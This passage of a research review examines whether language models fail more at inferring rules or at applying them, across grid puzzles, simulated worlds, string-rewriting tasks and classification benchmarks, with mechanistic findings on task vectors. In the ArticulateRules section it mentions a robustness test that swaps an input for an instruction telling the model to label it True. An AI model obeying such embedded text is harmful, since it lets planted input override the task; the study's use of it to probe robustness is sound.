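The last term in the formula matters too, because about 27% of o3's correct grids in text came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Its accuracy therefore overstates how often it found the intended idea. For people the figure was about 7%, or 9% excluding rules the graders couldn't classify. But people saw only images, and might also have noticed patterns in the digits if given them. The data on people came from an earlier study that kept no rules for wrong grids, so nobody can calculate how often those people misapplied a good rule.

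### Misreading the grid

Beger and colleagues also checked whether each grid showed the change the model's rule described. It did in over 90% of the cases they examined, including 97% for o3 with images. These results seem to conflict with the failure rates with images.

A grid can show the change the rule describes and still be wrong, for example if o3 removes the top and bottom objects but misjudges the size of the new grid or places an object one cell too far to the left. The graders found visual errors in 49% of o3's image puzzles, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Much of the loss with images therefore seems to come from misreading the input. This still counts as a failure of rule application, because the output isn't the one the rule requires, but training a model to follow its own rules more closely wouldn't fix it.

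The results with Python, which lets a model analyse an image with ordinary software, support this explanation. Python helped o3 somewhat with finding the rule and far more with producing the grid. Without it, o3 stated the intended rule for 30% of image puzzles and produced the correct grid for only about 10% of those puzzles. With Python, it stated the intended rule for 40% and produced the correct grid for 51% of those.

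Beger and colleagues suspect that models also have trouble writing out large grids. When puzzles were given as text, o3 scored 80% on those about counting, which usually have small outputs, while people scored 61%. On "clean up" puzzles, where the solver deletes stray cells and copies everything else, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. This comparison doesn't isolate copying, because models also often missed the intended idea in "clean up" puzzles. On the text versions, 52% of the models' rules that fitted the examples were unintended, compared with 30% across all topics.

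A model's rule for the same puzzle also varies between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 text puzzles three times, each model's rules fell into the same class on all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. Overall rates barely changed, so the table describes general tendencies, not fixed strategies for particular puzzles.

### Supplying the rules

If finding the rule is the main obstacle, supplying it should remove most failures. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four simulated worlds that a model explores by acting and observing the results. In Turn On Lights, each light's switch works only when a hidden condition holds, such as "light 2 is on and light 1 is off", and the model has 200 steps to turn on every light. In Repo System, the model installs software packages whose versions depend on one another in ways it can't see. In Energy Dispatch, it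 runs a power grid in which the efficiency of wind and solar power follows a hidden cycle. AI Trading is a stock market driven by hidden factors.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that models completed without the rules and then with them.

| Model | Turn On Lights | Repo System | Energy Dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44 → 100 | 66 → 97 | 30 → 17 |
| GPT-5 | 28 → 100 | 63 → 97 | 23 → 13 |
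| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 → 100 | 50 → 97 | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 → 97 | 48 → 57 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 → 33 | 19 → 50 | 0 → 0 |

AI Trading has no pass mark, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview's average profit doubled from 68% to 135% when it had the rules.

In Turn On Lights, *c* was effectively 1 for the strongest models, so their accuracy equals *r* + (1 − *r*) × *w*, which is at least *r*. If Gemini 3 Pro Preview applies rules it has discovered as well as rules it is given, it worked out the full set of rules in at most 44% of runs. People solved 82% of these tasks without being given the rules.

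Some of those failures happened before the model inferred anything from examples, because it had to collect the examples itself. Xu and colleagues read 47 of Gemini's failed runs and found poor exploration in 38 and memory problems in 27, but poor planning in only two. In a typical mistake, the model turned on light 2, found that light 3 now worked, and concluded that light 3 depended only on light 2, without ever testing whether light 1 mattered. The setup may have contributed to the memory problems. The prompt kept a record of actions and results but dropped the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to reconstruct its hypotheses at every step.

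Energy Dispatch is a clear exception. Even when given the rules, no model completed more than 20% of the tasks. The two models that did best without the rules did slightly worse with them, although with 30 tasks that could easily be chance. The model has to balance demand, cost, emissions and stability for 120 days, and three bad days in a row can end the run. The efficiency of wind and solar power also shifts by a random amount in each cycle, so a model that knows the form of the rule still has to estimate the numbers. Xu and colleagues conclude that leading models apply rules well but discover them poorly, which fits Turn On Lights and, for the top three models, Repo System, but not Energy Dispatch.

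The ability to use supplied rules also depends on how much a model reasons. When given the rules, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved 37% of the light puzzles at low reasoning effort and all of them at medium effort. Without the rules, it solved 8% at low effort, 17% at medium and 28% at high. Extra reasoning eliminated the model's failures in applying the rules, but it still failed most puzzles when it had to find the rules itself.

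### Enough examples and still no rule

Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested induction without exploration in *InductionBench*. They gave models enough examples to determine the rule, then graded the rule itself. The rules rewrite strings of letters, and each depends on only a few neighbouring letters. One rule changes *b* to *a* right after "ba", so "bab" becomes "baa". Mathematicians have proved that a limited set of examples identifies a function of this kind and that a fast algorithm can recover it. The models were told which kind of function to look for, how many letters it depended on and what alphabet it used. This excludes the endless rival rules that Goodman described.

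In one hard setting, each function consisted of three rewriting rules, used four letters and had a window of four letters. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini found 63% to 73% of the individual rules, depending on the type of function. But its complete set of rules reproduced all the examples for only one to three of the ten functions of each type (10% to 30%), and the other five models never achieved this.

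The scores are low partly because the marking is strict. If a model has an independent 73% chance of finding each of three rules, it has only a 39% chance of finding all three. One wrong extra rule can also make the whole set count as wrong, and between 31% and 40% of the rules that o3-mini proposed were wrong.

Prompt length may also be a problem. There are 340 strings of one to four letters in a four-letter alphabet, and the models saw about twice the minimum number of examples, so a prompt could contain about 680 pairs. Accuracy fell steeply as Hua and colleagues added examples, even though more examples should make the rule easier to identify. To check a candidate rule against 680 pairs, a model has to apply it 680 times, so finding a rule partly depends on applying it. A model that applies rules unreliably may reject a correct candidate or keep a bad one, and a grader who sees only the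 final rule will record a failure of induction. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by having a program check the candidates.

These results are also old, as o3-mini is no longer close to the frontier. A current model with access to a computer could write and run the known algorithm. Hua and colleagues anticipated this and prepared versions of the test that withhold the type of function or use functions that no known algorithm can reliably learn.

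### Whether longer reasoning hurts

Extra reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b find rules, but *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jin, Zhang and colleagues, found the opposite. Models were given records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that mixed ordinary rules with invented ones, and had to state the rules. Under the invented rules, a chess piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally, or a poker hand of prime numbers might beat three of a kind. Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one invented chess rule, the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

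The researchers read the models' reasoning in the failed cases. The most common mistake, which made up 40% to 61% of errors depending on the game and model, was forcing arithmetic onto things like card suits or the positions of chess pieces. Models also generalised from too few moves and invented rules that nothing in the record supported.

To explain this, Jin and colleagues treat reasoning as a series of corrections to an estimate. If *e* is the error in the model's current belief, then after step *k*

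*eₖ* = (1 − *γₖαₖ*) *eₖ*₋₁ − *γₖεₖ*

where *γₖ* is how far the model moves its belief at that step, *αₖ* is how well the step addresses the remaining error, and *εₖ* is random noise. A well-aimed step shrinks the old error but adds some noise, and a badly aimed one, with negative *αₖ*, makes the old error bigger. They conclude that expected error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is an ideal length.

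In this equation, the expected squared error falls and then rises only if later steps do more harm or less good than earlier ones. If the step size is constant, and the quality and noise of each step are independent and equally good on average throughout, the error moves in only one direction, either approaching a fixed level or continuing to grow. Later steps could plausibly be worse if the model no longer produces sensible ideas, but that is an additional assumption.

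The comparison between models also has problems. The reasoning version of DeepSeek had only 32 billion parameters, and the other reasoning models included QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini. Except for o3 and GPT-4o, the experiment may therefore have compared small reasoning models with larger ordinary ones. GPT-4o also judged whether each stated rule, including its own, was correct.

Jin and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving the reasoning models a template for breaking down the task, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With all three, the reasoning models overtook the others in most of the games, which suggests that reasoning isn't harmful in itself.

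Comparing one model with itself at different levels of effort is more informative, and this is possible with the gpt-oss-120b results and with o3's results on ConceptARC. With text input and no Python, raising o3's effort from low to medium increased its accuracy from 68% to 77%, but the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule barely rose, from 54% to 55%. Incorrect rules fell from 25% to 17%, while unintended ones rose from 21% to 28%. More reasoning seems to have helped o3 find a rule that fitted the examples, but not the one the puzzle's maker had in mind. With Python, however, the share of intended rules rose from 48% to 57%, so the pattern isn't consistent.

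### What carrying out a rule still costs

Newer models can still lose a good deal of accuracy even when they are given the rule. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models on invented rules, such as one saying that anyone who enters a forest catches fire, so that common sense would not help. Some questions require one rule, and others require up to eight in parallel. In the hardest questions, one rule's conclusion triggers the next, in chains of up to four steps.

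When the prompt contained only the rules needed for the question, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer 74% to 90% of the time. The models didn't have to infer any rules, so these scores measure *c* almost directly. Accuracy on each individual rule is higher. If errors are independent, a model that gets 80% of four-step questions right would get each step right about 95% of the time.

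Real collections of rules also contain many that don't apply to a given case. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the same kinds of questions with 1,000 rules in the prompt, so the models also had to choose which rules to use. GPT-5.1's average fell to 68%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got between 86% and 91% right when several rules applied side by side. When the rules formed a chain, GPT-5.5 got only 35% right with rules written in formal logic and 47% with rules in English, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 51% and 64%. Neither newer model took the test with only the relevant rules, so we can't tell how many of their errors came from picking the wrong rule. Small differences between these scores probably don't mean much. GPT-5.5 got 80% of single-rule questions in English right, while the older GPT-5.1 got all of them.

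Acting on a rule can also be harder than answering a question about it. In HERO'S JOURNEY, a text adventure by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), a model is given records of earlier adventurers and can use them to work out what defeats each guardian. In one task, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon needed, and the guardian's role determines its colour. In another group of tasks, class and role determine an extra step, such as a ritual, and when to perform it. The records always contain enough information to identify the rule, but they also include some irrelevant journeys.

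In one test format, the model only had to name the right weapon or procedure. In the other, it had to travel, buy things and fight, and could try again after a failure. When it had to act, GPT-5.4-mini scored 10 points lower on weapons and 27 points lower on procedures. Qwen3.5-27B scored 20 points lower on weapons but 11 points higher on procedures, where it could benefit from feedback in the game.

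The game score depends on how many attempts a model took as well as whether it succeeded, so these gaps aren't simply the share of tasks that the models failed. The score multiplies the success rate by (*n*/*t* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *t* is the number of attempts the model took and *n* is the number it would need to try every option. With five options, success on the first attempt earns full credit, but success on the second earns only 0.375. Still, a model that acted out its one-turn answers perfectly would score at least as well in the game as it did in one turn, because later attempts can only add credit. Where the game score is lower, something must have gone wrong between knowing the answer and carrying it out.

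Finding the rule was also hard in this game. When asked to state the rule, people scored about 30 points higher on average than the best model, although only seven people took part and each saw one version of every task. Sometimes both steps seem to fail. In the task where class determines the extra action and role determines its timing, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.42 out of 1 for stating the rule but only 0.03 for playing the game, while people scored 0.57 on both. Zheng and colleagues capped replies at 512 tokens, which may have disadvantaged models that rely on long reasoning.

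### Where the 2023 gap has closed

For short, explicit rules applied to text, reasoning models have mostly closed the gap that Qiu and colleagues found in GPT-4. When o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for a ConceptARC puzzle in text, they produced the right grid about 95% of the time. Several models solved every Turn On Lights task once they had the rules. In these cases, a model that gives a wrong answer has probably inferred the wrong rule, so reminding it to apply its rule carefully won't help much.

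The gap remains for rules about images, for rules that trigger one another and for tasks that require a long series of actions. Panda and colleagues' experiments with step-by-step arithmetic fit this pattern, since accuracy fell sharply as procedures got longer. It is less clear whether the gap remains for recursive grammars like those in MiniSCAN, where GPT-4 did worst. None of these newer experiments has a model apply such a grammar, and success with lists of simple conditions is weak evidence that a model could.

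The most recent evidence concerns reliability more than any particular kind of rule. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found that scores dropped when models had to get all four prompts in a family right. Occasional slips could explain most of that drop. A model with a 3% chance of error on each prompt would get all four right about 89% of the time, close to the 86% that the top five models averaged. The exam doesn't separate finding a rule from applying it, but it suggests that even a model with a very high *c* will sometimes decide two nearly identical cases differently.

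## Right answers reached without the right rule

Some of o3's correct ConceptARC grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. To see how this can happen, suppose a hidden rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so that [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7]. A model might infer from this example that the rule is "add 7 to the middle number, write the result twice, then write 7". This rule is wrong, but it gives the correct answer for every list that ends in 7, such as [11, 11, 7] for [3, 4, 7]. It fails on [3, 4, 2], which should become [6, 6, 2].

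A model might also get [3, 4, 7] right without inferring any rule it could state. It could adapt the answer from a similar example, or the examples could put it into an internal state that produces the right outputs.

### Stating the rule and answering, tested separately

The hidden rule above comes from *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which generated rules from five operations on lists of digits, such as adding, copying and swapping. In one prompt, a model saw five examples and had to state the rule. In another, it saw the same examples and had to give the output for a new list. The table gives the percentage of rules each model stated correctly, then the percentage of new lists it answered correctly.

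| Model | Three-number lists | Eight-number lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 / 68 | 33 / 42 |
| GPT-4 | 47 / 68 | 46 / 42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 / 79 | 24 / 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 / 30 | 16 / 9 |

On three-number lists, GPT-4o must have answered at least 27% of the problems correctly without stating the right rule when asked, which is about 40% of its right answers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the minimum is 35% of the problems, or 44% of its right answers.

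On eight-number lists, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B instead stated the rule more often than they answered correctly. So did Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on 8,000 problems with five-number lists, when it stated 89% of list rules correctly and answered 82% of new lists correctly. Stating a rule is therefore not always the harder task, and practice at it helps a lot.

### Whether answering is simply easier

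A model might guess an output more easily than a whole rule. To test this, Li, Cao and colleagues gave models three examples and changed one to break the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% at stating the rule, a relative drop of 74%, and from 66% to 15% at answering, a relative drop of 77%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's relative drops were 81% at stating the rule and 66% at answering. The researchers conclude that answering is no easier than stating the rule.

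The test shows that models weren't guessing blindly, because blind guesses wouldn't get worse when an example changed. But it doesn't measure how hard the task was, because even an easy task like reading a number off a page goes wrong if someone changes the number.

On one set of list problems, GPT-4o answered 76% correctly when it went straight to the output, but 56% when the prompt told it to state a rule and then apply it. It stated the right rule 46% of the time in both conditions. If GPT-4o had already been using the rules it would have stated, writing them down first shouldn't have lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. When it answered directly, it seems to have used something that the stated rule left out.

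Part of the gap comes from the prompt, however. After seeing five solved problems, GPT-4o stated 63% of the rules correctly and still answered 76% of the new lists correctly, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 13. It probably failed to state some rules earlier because the prompt didn't make clear what kind of statement the researchers wanted.

The researchers also added examples one at a time and recorded when each model first got the rule right and when it first got a fixed new item right. Models usually got the item right before the rule, but a single lucky answer counts as a first success, which weakens this evidence.

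### Reasoning from nearby examples

Li, Cao and colleagues propose that models rely on neighbour-based reasoning, in which a model answers a new item by using examples that resemble it. They measure resemblance with the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest difference at any one position:

*d*(*x*, *t*) = maxₖ |*xₖ* − *tₖ*|

Here *x* is the example list, *t* is the new list and *k* indexes the positions. The lists [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] differ only in the middle, by 1, so their distance is 1.

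The researchers then controlled which examples a model saw. With a radius of 1, a near example is within 1 of the new list at every position, a partly near example is within 1 at only some positions, and a far example is more than 1 away at every position. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five-number lists with five examples.

| Model | Random examples | All near | All partly near | All far |
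|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66 | 84 | 69 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 | 90 | 67 | 60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15 | 48 | 15 | 9 |

Every model did better with near examples and worse with only far ones. GPT-4o showed the same pattern when the researchers presented the rules as stories, code or strings of letters. There were exceptions with three examples instead of five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored 50% on lists with only far examples and 49% with random ones.

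Near neighbours can't explain most of the ordinary score, though. Two random digits are within 1 of each other 28% of the time, so a random five-number list is near the new one only about 0.2% of the time (0.28⁵). Fewer than one in a hundred sets of five random examples would contain a near example, yet GPT-4o got 66% right. It must have relied on partial resemblance, rules or both.

The corrupted-example test also suggests that GPT-4o wasn't just copying from the nearest example. If a model used only the nearest of three examples, corrupting one at random would affect about a third of its answers. GPT-4o lost more than three quarters of its correct answers, so it was evidently using several examples together.

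A model that does better on items close to its examples may still be using a rule. If it always wrote itself a rule, but often a faulty one, it would also do better on those items, because a faulty rule can still give the right answer near the examples it came from. For example, the faulty rule "add 7 to the middle number" works whenever the last number is 7.

To test how far the benefit extends, the researchers took problems that GPT-4o had answered correctly and gave it other lists with the same examples. Accuracy could exceed 90% for lists within 1 of the original item, but it fell with distance, to around 50% in one condition when the lists could be anywhere. It stayed high over greater distances when the examples were more widely spread. These results fall between those expected of a model that merely copied neighbours, which should score much lower than 50% on distant lists, and one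 with the correct rule, which should do equally well everywhere.

When the researchers excluded near examples by other measures, such as straight-line distance, accuracy hardly changed. They take this as support for their own measure. But their measure requires far examples to differ from the new list at every position, which is much stricter than being far away overall. Few random lists are close by straight-line distance, so excluding the close ones probably changed very little.

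They also suggest that models fall back on rules when no near examples are available. They took the problems that GPT-4o and Claude had solved from far examples alone and asked for a rule and then an answer, and both models got about 74% right. But the models had already solved these problems once, so a high score was likely whatever method they used.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Zheng and colleagues tested newer ones in their text adventure and reached a similarly mixed conclusion. They found some evidence of rule induction but suspect that models also succeed by relying on patterns in the context.

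### Arithmetic with a hole in the training data

Researchers can control everything a small enough model learns about a task. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. They then removed a square block of 441 sums, in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and trained the model on the rest. Although this was over 95% of the sums, the model failed in the middle of the square. It could still handle sums near the edges, where it had seen similar ones.

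Someone who has learned column addition can work out 50 + 51 without having practised it. Hu and colleagues therefore call the model's behaviour case-based, meaning its answers depend on having seen similar cases. A smaller square, with sides of 10 instead of 20, left no hole because every sum inside it had a close neighbour outside. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 also had holes.

Training the model to write out its working changed which problems it got wrong. It could now do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48. Both need 4 + 4 in the tens column, and the model had seen plenty of 4 + 4 in the ones column. But 47 + 48 also carries a 1 into the tens column, and nothing is ever carried into the ones column, so the training data contained no example of 4 + 4 + 1. The model had learned individual steps and could recombine them, but it couldn't work out a step it had never seen.

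Hu and colleagues put a short addition program in the prompt and trained models to quote the relevant line before each step. After training on 100 sums with up to five digits, GPT-3.5 got over 95% of 12-digit sums right. The models always chose the right line of the program. Their remaining errors came from misapplying it, when they got a basic operation wrong, such as removing the last digit from a list.

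Other experiments show that transformers can learn systematic rules without such help. In the parentheses experiment, most networks followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule on strings unlike any they had trained on. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found the same kind of split in 79 small models that turned English statements into questions. Some moved the first auxiliary verb to the front, and others moved the main clause's auxiliary, as English requires. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* also reports that small transformers tended strongly to apply rules when using information learned in training, but relied on resemblance when using information in the prompt.

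These results are compatible if what a model learns depends on the task. Choosing between two classes using one feature or a simple count may suit a small transformer better than carrying digits. The models' training also differed, so the task may not be the only reason for the different results.

### Examples compressed into an internal state

Research on the internals of language models shows how a model can use a rule without stating it. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token. In the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model has to predict "Yellow" from the vector at the last arrow.

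Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether this process splits into two parts, one that learns the task from the examples and one that applies it. In their notation,

*T*([*S*, *x*]) = *f*(*x*; *A*(*S*))

where *T* is the whole model, *S* is the set of examples and *x* is the new input. *A* turns the examples into a task vector, and *f* uses that vector to answer *x* without looking at the examples again.

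To test this, they ran the model on the examples with an unrelated input, such as "Plum", and saved the middle-layer vector at the last arrow. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and inserted the saved vector at the same layer. Across 18 simple tasks, including translating words and picking the first item of a list, this preserved about 80% to 90% of normal accuracy. With neither the vector nor the examples, the models got only 10% to 20% right.

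The inserted vector could also override the examples. When the prompt contained examples of taking the last item of a list but the inserted vector was for taking the first, LLaMA models returned the first item 78% of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the task information to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They shuffled the answers among a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed a pattern. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The function vector is the sum of those averages over the most influential heads (ten in GPT-J). With no examples in the prompt, adding the vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B.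 These figures cover only questions that the models got right when they had examples.

A vector saved while the model was reading "Plum" contains nothing about "Corn", so it can't depend on which examples resemble "Corn". The models therefore weren't relying on near neighbours in these tasks. But they already knew the tasks. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing it, and a model that has learned French needs only a signal that the task is translation. Models have no ready-made procedure for MIRAGE's invented rules, which may be why resemblance matters more there.

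There is only weak evidence that the vector states the rule. When Hendel and colleagues converted task vectors into the words they most resembled, the results sometimes included words that described the task, such as "English" for translation from French, although these words weren't in the prompt. But they appeared among many irrelevant words, and the results didn't amount to a rule that someone else could apply. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, which would make it more like a blend of cases than a stated rule. The paper describes the mechanism as still poorly understood.

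Later work suggests that models handle examples and written instructions in partly different ways. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from prompts such as "Map a country to its capital city" and compared them with vectors from examples of the same task. The two kinds of prompt shared only seven of their 20 most influential attention heads in the Llama 3.2 3B models, and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. The researchers tested only small models and didn't ask them to state rules. Still, if models use partly separate mechanisms for examples and instructions, a model that can answer from examples may not be able to write an instruction that produces the same answers.

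### Ten questions about the same puzzle

A single correct answer can come from a faulty rule, but ten correct answers are much less likely to. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *CONCEPTARC AT SCALE* to build ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new grid puzzles. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test items, compared with three test items in the original ConceptARC. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, had a raw accuracy of 63.5%. It got at least one item right in 93.2% of puzzles, but all ten right in only 23.2%.

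The table compares these results with two simple possibilities that have the same raw accuracy.

| | All ten right | Some right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23% | 70% | 7% |
| Independent errors | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% |
| Perfect on some puzzles, always wrong on the rest | 63% | 0% | 37% |

If every item had the same independent 63.5% chance of success, the model would get all ten right 0.635¹⁰, or about 1%, of the time. It did so more than 20 times as often, so its successes were concentrated in certain puzzles. This could be because it sometimes found the right rule and applied it reliably. But some puzzles are easier than others, which could also explain the pattern. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid but only 33% on those about counting.

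The model partly solved 70% of the puzzles, getting an average of about 58% of the items in them right. That average is too low to be explained only by occasional slips in applying a correct rule. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models often fail to consistently apply the rule they have inferred. But each response contained only one grid, so the model had to infer the rule again for every item and may have inferred different rules. When Beger and colleagues ran each puzzle three times, models gave the same class of rule every time for only a little over half the puzzles. A single wrong rule that happens to work for some grids would also produce the same scores.

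Flawed puzzles are unlikely to explain much of this. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand, and in 69% of them at least one of the models solved each of the ten items. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87% on the original ConceptARC puzzles, although Mondorf and colleagues consider the new ones no harder. They suspect some models saw the originals in training. They tested only open-weight models, so these scores don't show how consistent the strongest models are.

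They also trained a small network, VARC, from scratch on the puzzles. It has no language, so it can't state a rule. It learns one vector for each puzzle and uses it to turn new input grids into output grids. With three examples per puzzle, it got all ten items right in only 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, at a raw accuracy of 77%. If errors were independent, that raw accuracy would give all ten right in about 8% of puzzles. A system without language can evidently apply many rules consistently if it has enough examples.

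### What the internal clusters show

Mondorf and colleagues examined how the models represent puzzles by recording the internal vector at the end of the third example, before the model saw a test item. They measured how often two puzzles with the same label had more similar vectors than two with different labels, where 50% is chance. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles grouped mainly by grid layout in early layers and by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, in later layers. Grouping by operation peaked at 73%. At the same layer, grouping by the concept a puzzle was meant to test, such as "inside and outside", reached 65%.

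Visual similarity doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the peak fell by less than two points.

Grouping by which objects the operation applies to was much weaker, at 58%. A model that has inferred "recolour" but not "only the objects inside the box" would get some items right and others wrong, much like the partly solved puzzles. This connection is only a possibility, though. Mondorf and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational and that they haven't shown that models use these clusters when they answer. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues, by contrast, changed models' answers by inserting vectors.

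### Whether strict rules are the right standard

All these tests count a departure from the rule as a failure. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* that this is the wrong standard for natural language, and that a model's failure to follow strict rules "may be a feature rather than a bug".

They argue that people don't use language by strict rules either. A rule that combines the meanings of the two words correctly describes a green cube, but it fails for green tea, which is more yellow than green, and misses most of what matters about a green card. Speakers instead learn a very large number of constructions, which are patterns that pair a form with a use and often have open slots, such as "X is the new Y". People readily accept "50 is the new 40" but would be puzzled by "103 is the new 101", and no general rule about nouns or numbers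 predicts the difference. Knowing which new phrases work takes sensitivity to context, frequency and resemblance to familiar phrases, which a strict rule would ignore.

The choice of standard can change an experiment's result. Weissweiler and colleagues describe a study in which language models did badly at judging whether sentences were grammatical when the researchers scored the models' answers against fixed yes-or-no labels. Other researchers compared the probabilities that models gave the sentences with the human participants' graded judgements and found a strong positive correlation.

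The failures in MIRAGE, in Hu and colleagues' addition task and in ConceptARC-100 still count as failures under this argument. Each of those tasks has an exact rule, and Weissweiler and colleagues accept that rules are essential in mathematics, logic and programming. They also use "rule" more narrowly, to mean a general pattern that ignores context and frequency. A function that fixes the correct output for every input can depend on any amount of context, so a flexible learner's answers can still be right or wrong.

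Their argument is stronger where nobody can write the function down, as with many everyday judgements. A model that extends examples by resemblance may then do better than one that follows a short but crude rule, but only if it responds to the same resemblances that people care about. A few correct answers on familiar-looking cases can't establish that it does. Testing this requires comparing its judgements with people's, both on similar-looking cases that deserve different answers and on different-looking cases that deserve the same one.

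## Models that classify accurately but cannot state their rule

A model that answers from nearby examples, or through an internal vector that contains no words, may have no accurate answer when asked what rule it uses. To test whether a model can state its rule, a researcher first has to know which rule describes the model's answers. For example, a model may label "pig dog 4 cat lizard" as True and explain that the string contains an animal. That explanation is false if the model checks for the word "cat".

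### Twenty-nine simple rules

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, built ArticulateRules, a dataset with 29 types of rule, such as "starts with the word W", "contains the word W and a digit" and "the words are in alphabetical order", where W changes from one problem to the next. Each input is normally a string of five lower-case words or digits, labelled True or False. The prompt contains dozens of labelled strings and a statement that the pattern is simple enough to explain in plain English. The model then has to label a new string, choose between two statements of the rule (one of which contradicts the examples), or write the rule in its own words.

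The researchers also altered strings in 15 ways to check whether a model's labels follow the intended rule. They might replace "cat" with the Spanish "gato", change "paris" to "parisian", put a space inside "frog", or replace the whole string with an instruction to label it True. Altered strings also settle details that ordinary ones leave open, such as whether "DOG" counts as "dog" when every ordinary example is in lower case. When the model learned only from examples in the prompt, half of them were altered, but never in the way used in the test.

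A stated rule counted as correct if it meant the same as the intended rule, or if it was a different rule that described the model's labels on both ordinary and altered strings. A model that truthfully reported an unintended rule would therefore get credit. Sherburn and colleagues reviewed hundreds of answers by hand and never found such a case. The wrong statements all conflicted with the examples.

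For each model, the researchers picked the three rules on which it labelled ordinary strings most accurately. The table gives average scores on those rules, in percent. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller models from the GPT-3 family.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings | Labels altered strings | Picks the rule from two options | States the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 96 | 82 | 51 | 0 |
| Babbage | 92 | 73 | 51 | 0 |
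| Curie | 94 | 76 | 44 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |

The last column is equivalent to one correct statement out of 96 for Curie, seven for GPT-3 and 69 for GPT-4, with 32 problems for each of three rules. GPT-3 labelled strings almost as well as GPT-4, so poor classification can't account for its poor explanations. Its difficulty also wasn't just in composing a sentence, because it did no better than chance when choosing the correct sentence from two options.

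GPT-4 stated one of its three rules correctly every time but averaged only about 58% on the other two. The three rules differ from model to model, and these scores don't measure accuracy on all 29 rules. Sherburn and colleagues think part of GPT-4's lead may come from OpenAI having trained it to follow instructions, unlike the GPT-3 models.

### Training GPT-3 to classify and then to explain

GPT-3 labelled more than 90% of ordinary strings correctly for only five of the 29 rule types. Rewording the prompt, adding examples and asking for chain-of-thought made little difference, but fine-tuning on 300 problems raised the number of rule types from five to 20. The researchers kept ten of these and trained the model on another 500 problems with altered strings. It then labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for all ten.

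When Sherburn and colleagues asked this model to state its rule, it failed in all 200 attempts. When choosing between two options, it averaged 54%, barely better than guessing. But its scores on individual rules were often far from 50%. It picked the right option 84% of the time for "contains the words W and W′" and only 8% of the time for "does not start with the word W". Guessing wouldn't produce a 92% error rate, so something superficial about the options, perhaps the word "not", probably influenced its choices. Sherburn and colleagues raise a similar concern about high scores, since a model could pick whichever option most resembles the inputs.

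The researchers then trained the model on correct explanations for nine of the rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten, and 5%, 15% and 40% on the other three. Similar training on the two-option questions raised the average score from 54% to 79%. The training material covered only ten types of rule and 500 explanations, so the researchers don't rule out that a better method would succeed.

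Some answers that scored zero were partly right. The model often found the right word but not what the rule required of it. When the rule was that the input ends with "sharp", the model wrote that the input contains "sharp" and a noun. When the rule was that the input does not contain "suffix", it wrote that the input contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s".

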